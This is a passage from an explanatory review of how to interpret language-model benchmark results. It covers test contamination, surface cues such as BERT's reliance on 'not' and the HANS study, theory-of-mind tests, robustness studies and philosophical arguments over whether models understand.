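The search found duplicates of every item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and of 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces and 0.27% of those for MBPP.

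The researchers call their figures lower bounds, but mistakes by the judge could also inflate them. The judge accepted as duplicates up to 5.5% of the pairs they had labelled as non-duplicates. With 100 candidates for each item, an error rate of 1% would give most items at least one false match. The CodeForces figure therefore depends on a second check the researchers ran with a stronger model. The MBPP figure is safer because about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates.

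To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test and scored it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. Training on exact copies had almost the same effect, while training on similar texts did little. In a more realistic mixture, with four duplicates of each chosen item among 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than models trained on no duplicates at all. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the comparison model getting worse.

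Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to other items in the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related tests is mixed. Accuracy on a related detective test stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test from the start, so a real improvement might not have shown up. Reworded logic puzzles barely helped even on the test they came from. Duplicates of half the items in MBPP raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points, and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by nearly 12.

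These results weaken the inference from GSM1k. Its problems were written to match an old test, much as the untouched half of MuSR resembles the other half, so practice on the old test could raise scores on them too. GSM1k can show that a model isn't just repeating stored answers, but not that its skill extends beyond that kind of problem.

### How new an item must be

A model that improves on MuSR problems it has never seen has learned something about how to solve such problems, rather than memorised their answers. Students learn from past papers in much the same way. Whether this counts as contamination depends on how different test items have to be from the training data.

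Grzankowski and colleagues ask how much a false belief task must differ from published versions to count as new. In these tasks, a character doesn't see somebody move an object, and the model must say where the character will look for it. Changing only the names may not be enough. A different situation with different beliefs would be a better test. They call the question "murky", and think a deflationist who appeals to contamination should be ready to answer it.

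Not every resemblance between a test item and the training data can count as contamination, because human learning would then be contaminated too. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that earlier exposure affects people's scores on cognitive tests, and that even human creativity relies on reworking familiar material. A deflationist can fairly reply that a language model is trained on far more text than any person has read, so a puzzle that is new to a student may be routine for the model. Applying the same standard to both may therefore require giving them different questions.

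How much novelty a test needs also depends on what the tester wants to find out. Yang and colleagues describe a pair of GSM8k problems that differ only in names and numbers. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The answer to each is the sum of the other two people's present ages, which is 50 for Emil's problem and 47 for Diane's. A model that repeated the stored answer would get Emil's problem wrong, so a correct answer is evidence that the model has learned the steps for problems of this type. To learn whether it can work out a method for itself, the tester needs a problem of another type. Problems that nobody had solved, such as the open mathematical questions that AI systems have since settled, provide stronger evidence because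 no solution existed for a model to store.

In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues kept the type of problem the same but removed the familiar facts. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones. Written rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original reported 14 casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. A model could answer from the text it was given, but facts it had learned about the real subject would no longer help.

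All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the largest drop for any model on one class of question was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% across all questions, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many mistakes. But if the models had been recalling facts instead of reading, they should often have given the real-world answer to a fictitious question. They did so in only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these reasoning questions. Familiar content evidently helps models reason, though it accounts for a small part of their success here, and Tighidet and colleagues do not determine how it helps.

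### What a contamination claim must predict

A deflationist who attributes a model's success to leaked test items can make the claim testable by saying what kind of leak occurred and what other results to expect if it did.

| Claim about the training data | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It contained exact copies | The model can reproduce items, and does worse on new or renumbered ones | An equal score on new items, if the score is low enough to leave room for a gap |
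| It contained reworded versions | The model does better on items with duplicates, or on that test but not on related ones | A similar gain on related tests that the model can partly solve |
| It contained similar material | Accuracy falls as items become less like the training data, on a measure of similarity chosen beforehand | Equal accuracy on items that the measure classes as unlike the data |

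A claim that a model succeeded by memorising leaked test items should also specify how much of the score the leak explains. A deflationist who chooses the measure of similarity between test items and training data only after seeing the results can make it fit any result. The deflationist could then attribute every success to similar items in the training data, and no success could count as evidence of competence.

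If leaked test items explain a model's successes, the model should fail less often on tests where many items leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training. Before they trained it further, Olmo 3 solved only 36.9% of the puzzles, so it must have failed on some whose exact text was in its training data.

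## Putting successes down to surface cues

A model can pass a test whose questions it has never seen if the wording gives the answers away. Similarly, if most statements containing "always" on a true-or-false exam are false, a student who notices the pattern can beat chance without knowing the subject. The word "always" is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that lets a test-taker predict the right answer without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

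In the odds formula, a suspected cue has the same effect as suspected stored answers. It lowers the probability that the test was clean, so a success counts for less. New questions can expose stored answers, but if the same people write them in the same style, they will probably contain the same cue as the old ones, and a model that relies on it will do just as well. To test whether a model relies on a cue, a researcher has to change the questions so that the cue no longer points to the right answer.

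### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues call the usual argument from such changes the robustness strategy. It has three steps:

- If a model has a capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
- The model fails on a task of that type.
- The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and anyone who credited the model with it should become less confident.

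Researchers usually look for the failure with a perturbation test, which changes an item slightly to see whether the model still answers correctly. Some changes, such as renaming the characters, should not affect the answer. Others should reverse it, and these are harder to pass by following a cue, because the cue stays the same while the right answer changes. A change can also make a task harder, and inflationists say this happens when letter puzzles use a shuffled alphabet.

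People fail perturbation tests too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with models' answers to an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon refuses because "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the story said that the mother had died in the crash. In both cases, a familiar question seems to prompt a familiar answer too quickly. One such mistake is compatible with understanding, but Grzankowski and colleagues grant that people may be less prone to the riddle mistake. Researchers need to know how people do on the same altered items to judge how much a model's failure counts against understanding.

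### BERT and the word "not"

Two studies from 2019 show the strategy at its best. Both tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, that is, trained it further on labelled examples of one task, and it then chose among fixed answers rather than holding a conversation.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports BERT's results on a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. A warrant is an assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the incorrect one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best run scored 77%, while people with no training in the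 task averaged 79.8%.

The strongest single cue that Niven and Kao found was the word "not". In 64% of items it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and in those items that warrant was correct 61% of the time. They then fine-tuned BERT on the warrants without the claims or reasons. That isn't enough information to judge an argument, but BERT's best run still scored 71%.

Next, they added a mirror image of every item. Changing the claim to "Google is a harmful monopoly" makes the other warrant correct. Each warrant is then correct in one version and wrong in the other, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

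Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair description of the BERT they fine-tuned on the original items, which rewarded it for following the cues. But their result doesn't show that BERT could not have learned the task from better examples. BERT did beat chance after training that included negated claims. Niven and Kao attributed this to further cues in the combination of claim and warrant, but they left the evidence for a later paper, so this explanation had much less support than their explanation of the original results.

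McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named the cues they were looking for and built a test around them. In their task, called natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence must be true if the premise is. They suspected that models had adopted three rules, each of which often works but sometimes fails:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise implies any sentence made up of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".
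- **Subsequence:** a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

MNLI, a standard training set for the task, favored learning these rules. It contained 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it.

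McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set of 30,000 items called HANS. The three rules give the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT and three other models, all trained on MNLI, got nearly everything right in the first half. In the second half, most of their scores were below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. If odd sentences had merely reduced the models to guessing, they would have scored near chance. Following the three rules would produce scores far below chance, and it is hard to think of another explanation for such scores.

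The sentences were not too hard for people. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so their mistakes probably didn't come from the same rules.

BERT might have been unable to learn the difference, or its training data might have rarely required it to. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, so the original training data were much of the problem. But when they left some types of sentence out of the added examples, BERT handled some of the missing types and scored 0% on others.

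Later models have largely escaped the problem. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists scores of 98% to 99% for two of them on the overlap part of HANS, where the overlap rule alone would give 50%. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with only pretraining did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt but much better with one. They also searched the data they had used to train two similar models and found almost no trace of HANS. Size alone may not explain the improvement, because *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after the same fine-tuning. The 2019 results are strong evidence about BERT, but a deflationist can't apply them to a current model without testing it.

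### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states. Psychologists have mainly tested it with the false belief task, in which a character does not see an object being moved. When Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner asked children in the early 1980s where such a character would look for the object, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the place where the character had left it, but 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did.

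In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as children, and argued that the ability had emerged from training on language. Tomer Ullman replied the same month with small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's tasks, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it contained chocolate. By keeping the plot and changing the right answer, Ullman tested the deflationist assumption that the model followed a familiar plot. He also argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average score, but that is a judgement about how to weigh evidence, which can't be tested by altering stories.

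Kosinski's published 2024 study had stricter controls. Each of its 40 tasks included matched stories in which the character's belief was true, along with reversed versions, and a model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly on all eight stories. A model that always predicted a false belief would have solved none. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier research. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the familiar-plot explanation, though no set of controls covers every possible alteration to the stories.

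*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), by Strachan and colleagues, compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs but did poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. An inflationist could suggest that GPT-4 had understood the stories but avoided committing to an answer. Strachan and colleagues checked this by asking whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 then did well. Follow-up tests also cast doubt on Llama 2's success. It had outscored people on the original faux pas test, but further versions suggested that it was simply biased towards saying that the speaker didn't know.

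Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, attributed part of models' success on the false belief task to the verb "thinks". They gave 17 models 192 versions of the task, based on 12 stories. In half of the versions, the main character sees the object being moved and so has a true belief. Half end with a phrase such as "John thinks the wine is in the", and half with one such as "John goes to get the wine from the". The versions are also evenly split by which of the two places the story mentions first. A model's answer was whichever place it gave the higher probability as the next word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of the OLMo family of models and did not find the stories there.

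"Thinks" raised accuracy when the belief was false and lowered it when the belief was true. The pattern was already present in most sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining:

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
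| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

If tested only on false beliefs, with questions that use the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model would score 94%. With true beliefs included, it averages 56% on that wording, barely better than guessing. The largest model averages 79% when the question uses "goes to get" instead, so the word "thinks" can't account for all of its success.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned a real feature of English. Speakers often say "Alex thinks" when they doubt that Alex is right, so the verb hints at a mistaken belief. To test whether this affected the answers, they measured how a model's internal activity differed between the two wordings, then added that difference while the model processed "goes to get" questions. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as the explanation predicts.

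They do not conclude that the models lack theory of mind, because a cue can interfere with an ability a model has. But they argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. That standard is too strict as it stands, since adults who took the same test also found true beliefs somewhat harder, and the verb seems to influence people in a similar way. How much worse the models do on true beliefs is better evidence that they lack theory of mind than the fact that they do worse at all.

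The format of the answers can matter even more than the wording of the question. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 900 questions on stories about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes. It scored 34.0% without answer options and 92.4% with seven to choose from. If it had known 34% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored only about 43% with options.

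A deflationist can say that the options contained cues or made the wrong answers easy to eliminate, which is why the paper treats the score without options as the main one. An inflationist can say that the open format requires something besides tracking beliefs, and that the options removed that requirement. For two other models, the paper checked which paragraph of the story most influenced correct choices. In 74% to 75% of cases it was the paragraph that determined the answer, so those models were not simply ignoring the story. This doesn't explain Claude's gap of 58 points. A more direct check would be to show a model the options without the story, much as Niven and Kao showed BERT the warrants without the argument.

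### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models that correctly answer one kind of question about a concept can also answer other kinds. A model might correctly define a haiku, for example, but fail to recognise one. The paper calls this combination a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and argues that no person who understood the concept would answer this way.

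The argument relies on a "keystone set", the smallest set of questions that nobody could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. The experiments used a single request for a definition as the keystone, with concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. After defining a concept, a model had to classify examples, write an example that met given requirements and edit an incomplete one.

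The models misclassified 28% of the examples, but the paper reports a "potemkin rate" of about 55% because it doubles the error rate on tasks where guessing would be right half the time. A rate of 100% therefore corresponds to chance. Critics have objected that this makes the numbers look worse. The doubling is sensible if a model knows some answers and guesses the others, because it gets half of its guesses wrong, so twice the error rate estimates how often it guessed. But a reader who takes 55% to be the share of wrong answers will think the models did worse than chance.

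A bigger weakness is the paper's assumption that people who give a correct definition would do much better than the models on the other tasks. That may well be true, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and the experiments included no human comparison. A deflationist who cites the potemkin rate is relying on the same assumption.

A second measure in the paper avoids this problem because it tests whether models are consistent with themselves, which does not depend on what people would do. Models produced examples of a concept and then judged whether those examples fitted it. Without the doubling, the share of judgments that contradicted the model's own examples ranged from 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, to 32% for GPT-4o.

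### How robust the best models are now

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the robustness of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

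The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of the fall comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

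The mistakes were much less concentrated within families. If a model lacked the ability that a family tests, it should tend to fail all four questions, but failing one only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on just one question. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three questions. This suggests that the models failed because of something in the particular question more than a general lack of the ability.

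An inflationist can add that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position, which are weak evidence about whether a model understands language. On families with no images, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% even when they had to be right all 16 times. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

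A deflationist can answer that an ability which fails when someone rearranges a picture or a sentence is not the general ability people mean by understanding. Kelly and colleagues say that top models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. But somebody guessing among four options would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time, so the scores on a single try are better evidence of capability.

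The figures on familiar wording don't strongly support either side. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle, such as the surgeon riddle, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes fit the surface-cue hypothesis closely, but most of the others need a different explanation. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the mistakes.

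The human comparison is incomplete because nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. People scored 90.8% on the original questions, after Kelly and colleagues had removed any that fewer than three out of four people solved. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each of four questions, they would get all four right only 68% of the time. People's mistakes may also be concentrated on particular questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that when people got a second try at reasoning questions they had got wrong, their first and second answers were moderately consistent.

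People and models also struggled with different tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. A deflationist therefore has to say which departures from human performance are evidence that a model lacks a capacity and which are incidental, a difficulty Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. If every departure counted, a model could be judged to lack a capacity because it was better than people at logic.

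## Discounting successes because of how models are built or trained

Some deflationists discount a model's successes because of what the model is. They argue that a correct answer is no evidence of understanding, because the model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices (grids of numbers), or lacks the kind of history that gives words a meaning. Unlike doubts about a particular test, such as suspicions of leaked questions or surface cues, this argument applies to every success, including those on future tests, so writing better questions can't rebut it.

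### Four forms of the argument

Grzankowski and colleagues call this the etiological strategy because it appeals to causes, either the training that produced the model or the mechanism that produces its answers. Critics who make a superfluity argument claim that these causes fully explain the behaviour, so there is no reason to posit a mental capacity. Those who make an exclusion argument claim that the causes are of the wrong kind, which rules out the capacity as the explanation.

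| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Based on training | A model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of consciousness, because it learned to predict text that includes people's descriptions of their experiences. | Fluent text is no evidence that a model understands meaning, because understanding comes only from conversing with people and working out what they intend, and the model learned by predicting words. |
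| Based on mechanism | An apparent assertion is no evidence that a model has beliefs, because next-token prediction fully explains it. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game gives no evidence that it can feel pain, because only a system with a body can feel pain, and matrix multiplication needs no body. |

Superfluity and exclusion arguments have different effects in the odds formula, in which a success divides the odds of competence by 1 − P(c|not-h), where c is the hypothesis that a model without the competence would not pass. If a superfluity argument works, such a model would pass anyway, so P(c|not-h) is 0 and the success leaves the odds unchanged. An exclusion argument sets the odds at zero before the test, so no success can raise them. An inflationist can answer a superfluity argument by showing that the success needs more explanation, but can answer an exclusion argument only by disputing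 the reason for starting at zero.

### Whether next-token prediction leaves anything to explain

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a superfluity argument. The deflating explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

Explaining a model's success by its mechanism often doesn't rule out explaining it by the model's beliefs or understanding. Most people accept that brain activity and thirst both explain why a person reaches for a glass of water. A deflationist who says that matrix multiplication leaves no room for beliefs must either say the same about neurons or explain why the two cases differ. Explanations based on training have a similar problem, because "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and continuing "All men are mortal,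 Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. A model that continues the sum is predicting the next token whether it adds the numbers or recalls the answer.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training and consciousness are competing explanations for a model's reports of consciousness. A model can describe pain convincingly if it has learned what people say about pain, so its training may explain its reports completely. Getting unfamiliar sums right is different, because the model needs some way of working them out.

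A deflationist may not need to show that the explanations compete. If next-token prediction explained everything, there would be no reason to add beliefs to the account, even if adding them were consistent. People have a reason to believe in human thirst beyond what it explains, since they have felt it themselves. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether next-token prediction explains as much as it seems to.

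Explaining a model's successes as next-token prediction is appealing mainly because it is simpler than attributing theory of mind to the model, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equal. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that they are not, because next-token prediction is compatible with any output and so doesn't predict any particular one. GPT-3.5 was predicting tokens both when it correctly said that a misleading label would fool a character and when it wrongly said the same about a transparent bag. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with explaining everything people do as matter in motion. The hypothesis that a model has theory of mind is more informative because it predicts that the model will also pass other tests of that ability.

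A deflationist might reply that the facts about training do predict that small changes to the questions will make the model fail. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a separate hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A next-token predictor could do that, or it could keep track of what each character believes. They are right that the phrase "next-token prediction" doesn't settle which, but a deflationist can get predictions from the training process by being more specific. For instance, if training draws models towards probable text, they should make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unusual string of words. Testing this could support or refute the deflationist's claim about training.

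### "Just" a next-token predictor

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise what they call "Justaism", the habit of dismissing models as "just" something simple without saying which capacity they lack. The most common version is that a system trained on a simple objective must itself be simple. They reply that the same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", because evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, but it doesn't show that predicting text has produced one that thinks. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that humans may have evolved in a richer environment than internet text.

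They also point out that many models are no longer trained only to predict the next token. Posttraining rewards models for helpful answers and correct solutions, although most of the data and computing power still go into pretraining. The argument from simple objectives remains prominent enough that Keller and Eisenmann (2026) devote part of their review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, to answering it. They observe that researchers know a model's objective, training data and architecture, yet keep failing to predict its abilities from them.

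In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that the reasons for calling a model a next-token predictor also support calling it more than that. A stricter critic could say that the model only crunches numbers and does nothing with words. The natural reply is that developers optimised it to predict words, but they then optimise it to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it does those things too. The paper compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as a toy.

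They also imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction can't explain why the baseball model knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. These arguments don't establish understanding, and the paper leaves open whether models grasp meaning. Even a pocket calculator is more than a number cruncher in this sense, since its makers designed it to answer sums. Not everyone who uses the phrase "next-token prediction" means to belittle models. Murray Shanahan, whom the paper quotes as a proponent of the view, considers it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before.

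Another version of Justaism is that a model is "just a machine" and so can't have cognition. This follows if cognition is human by definition, but Hussain and colleagues think that definition is too restrictive to be useful. Researchers on animals learned a good deal by extending terms such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" beyond humans. A milder version is that claims of machine thought need strong evidence, because people readily attribute thought even to very simple programs. That is a reason to start with a low probability that a model thinks, but evidence could still raise it.

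### Arguments from the nature of meaning

Hussain and colleagues exempt Bender and Koller from their criticism because Bender and Koller do specify what models lack, namely the communicative intents behind the text. Bender and Koller conclude by reasoning, without relying on test results, that a model which learns from text alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

This argument is the deflationist's best case. It concerns what a system can learn from a certain kind of data, not how well the system will do on exams. Text is full of regularities, and a system that learned enough of them might score very highly without connecting any words to the world. High scores therefore don't count against the argument, and an inflationist has to challenge its reasoning, as Søgaard does.

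Another reply is that posttraining supplies some of what text lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues find it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions at that stage, when the reward depends on an estimate of what people prefer. A deflationist could answer that a preference for one reply over another gives little information about what the words in either reply refer to.

The price of this immunity to high scores is that the deflationist can't cite low scores as support. If a model without understanding is just as likely to score highly as a model with it, it is also just as likely to score badly. The general rule is that a person's confidence before a test must equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how probable they think each result is:

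P(not-h) = P(not-h|success) × P(success) + P(not-h|failure) × P(failure).

Suppose a deflationist is 80% sure that a model does not understand, and gives it an even chance of failing a test. If a failure would raise their confidence to 90%, a success must lower it to 70%. If they had instead thought failure 80% likely, a success would have to lower their confidence to 40%. If a success would leave their confidence at 80%, a failure must leave it there too. Besides making the a priori argument, Bender and Koller predicted that such systems would fail sensitive tests, and results can count against that prediction.

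An inflationist whose case rests on exam results has to accept that low scores weaken it. A deflationist can therefore still cite low scores against that case, even if their own argument rests on the nature of meaning.

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), GPT-3 got 74.5% of false belief items right and people got 82.7%. The paper uses the term "axiomatic rejection" for the a priori view held without exception, which is that GPT-3 cannot reason about beliefs because of the kind of thing it is. Anyone who holds this view must conclude from GPT-3's success that the test is flawed, and no behaviour could settle the question. Under the opposite position, the "duck test", the score counts as evidence of the ability, which is how researchers often interpret similar successes by infants and apes.

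According to the paper, Ullman takes a position between these two and allows that such tests may be valid for people but not for models. Researchers can investigate this view if those who hold it say which process people, but not models, use to pass the tests.

### When a different method counts against a model

People and models may well solve the same problem in different ways. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that any substantial difference in method shows that a model's solution isn't general, even if the model does as well as people or better. But a model that has learned a procedure that works for all additions can add, whether or not people use the same procedure.

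A model's method matters when it limits what the model can do. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries, but it would not contain 1,000 + 1. A model that relied on this table would lack a general ability to add, even if people used such tables too.

Millière and Rathkopf see mechanistic chauvinism in the debate over grammar. Models' judgements about which sentences are acceptable often align closely with people's. Yet many linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny that models have real competence in syntax, on the grounds that models are statistical systems trained to predict words. Millière and Rathkopf cite growing evidence that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, though perhaps through different computations from those the linguists propose.

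They accept that research has to begin by comparing models with people and can reasonably ask which algorithm a model uses, but they set aside the physical material the algorithm runs on. If competence requires living tissue by definition, no experiment could show that a language model is competent, and the question is no longer empirical.

This limit applies to definitions, so a theory can still hold that some capacity depends on biology. For example, evidence from animals that feeling pain requires a certain kind of body would be grounds for doubting that a language model can feel pain. But cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, so an argument for excluding language models can't assume that it does.

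### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, accuses the philosopher Luciano Floridi of excluding models by definition. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires processing meanings, and models process only the formal structure of text, so models lack intelligence. The argument is valid, but Gilestro objects that Floridi never says what evidence would count against the claim about formal structure. According to Gilestro, Floridi's 2023 case also cited models' failures at simple mathematics and in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with them. As models improved, Gilestro argues, Floridi changed his criteria from performance to mechanism but still concluded that models lack intelligence.

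Changing a criterion can be reasonable. In one study that Gilestro cites, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and GPT-4.5 later did better than chance in the original three-party version of the Turing test. Many philosophers had rejected the test long before, so they had nothing to retract. People who had accepted it might reasonably have concluded from these results that it was easier than it seemed. They should then say so and explain what they would accept instead.

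Inflationists can also make their view true by definition. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* discusses the work of the philosopher Ned Block, who warned that definitions based on behaviour may count too many things as having minds. Grzankowski and colleagues mention accounts of belief so undemanding that simple chatbots and chess computers would count as having beliefs. If having beliefs requires no more than making simple assertions, any fluent system has them, and no test of a fluent system could show otherwise.

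*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) adopts the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write. On this definition, a system that has mastered the patterns in text has mastered language, and Borchmann says that whether it has human-like understanding "is irrelevant". Borchmann adds that nobody requires a calculator to understand "1 + 2" before using it. This comparison is a good reason to use language models, but it doesn't support the inflationist view, because most people would say that the calculator doesn't understand.

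In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They recommend starting from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. A deflationist can accept that it answers questions in the sense that a search engine does. If "answering" already implies understanding, the observation assumes the point in dispute.

Grzankowski and colleagues' own modest inflationism faces a version of this problem. They would credit a model with beliefs if it had internal states that represent the world as being a certain way and play the causal role that beliefs usually play. They consider the objection that such states count as beliefs only because of how they have defined "belief", and reply that the states are a real kind of mental state, though leaner than human belief. The reply is stronger if these states explain what a model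 does in new situations. Even then, a deflationist could grant that models have lean beliefs but deny that they have the richer kind.

A definition based only on behaviour can be hard to meet. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) say that a system understands a subject if, on questions drawn from it, its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7 out of 1, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very low limit, such as 0.001. They judged that the models of the time met both conditions only in narrow subjects, such as naming capital cities. The limit on ridiculous answers is still demanding. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 got 2% to 4% of easy questions wrong. If a tenth of those mistakes were ridiculous, the rate would be 0.2% to 0.4%, at least twice the limit. However, Kelly and colleagues had deliberately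 chosen questions that some earlier model had failed.

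## Putting failures down to unfair tests

When a language model fails a test, an inflationist can argue that the model has the ability but the test also required something else. In the odds formula, this suspicion lowers P(a|h), the probability that the test was fair if the model is competent. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, a failure multiplies the odds of competence by 0.8 instead of 0.1.

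Psychologists who study children often put failures down to the test rather than the child. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, well before they can say the names, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea to language models. They define a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. Removing a demand is different from making a test easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder but still measure arithmetic, whereas putting the sums into stories adds a demand.

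### Two conditions for the excuse

Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary task demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

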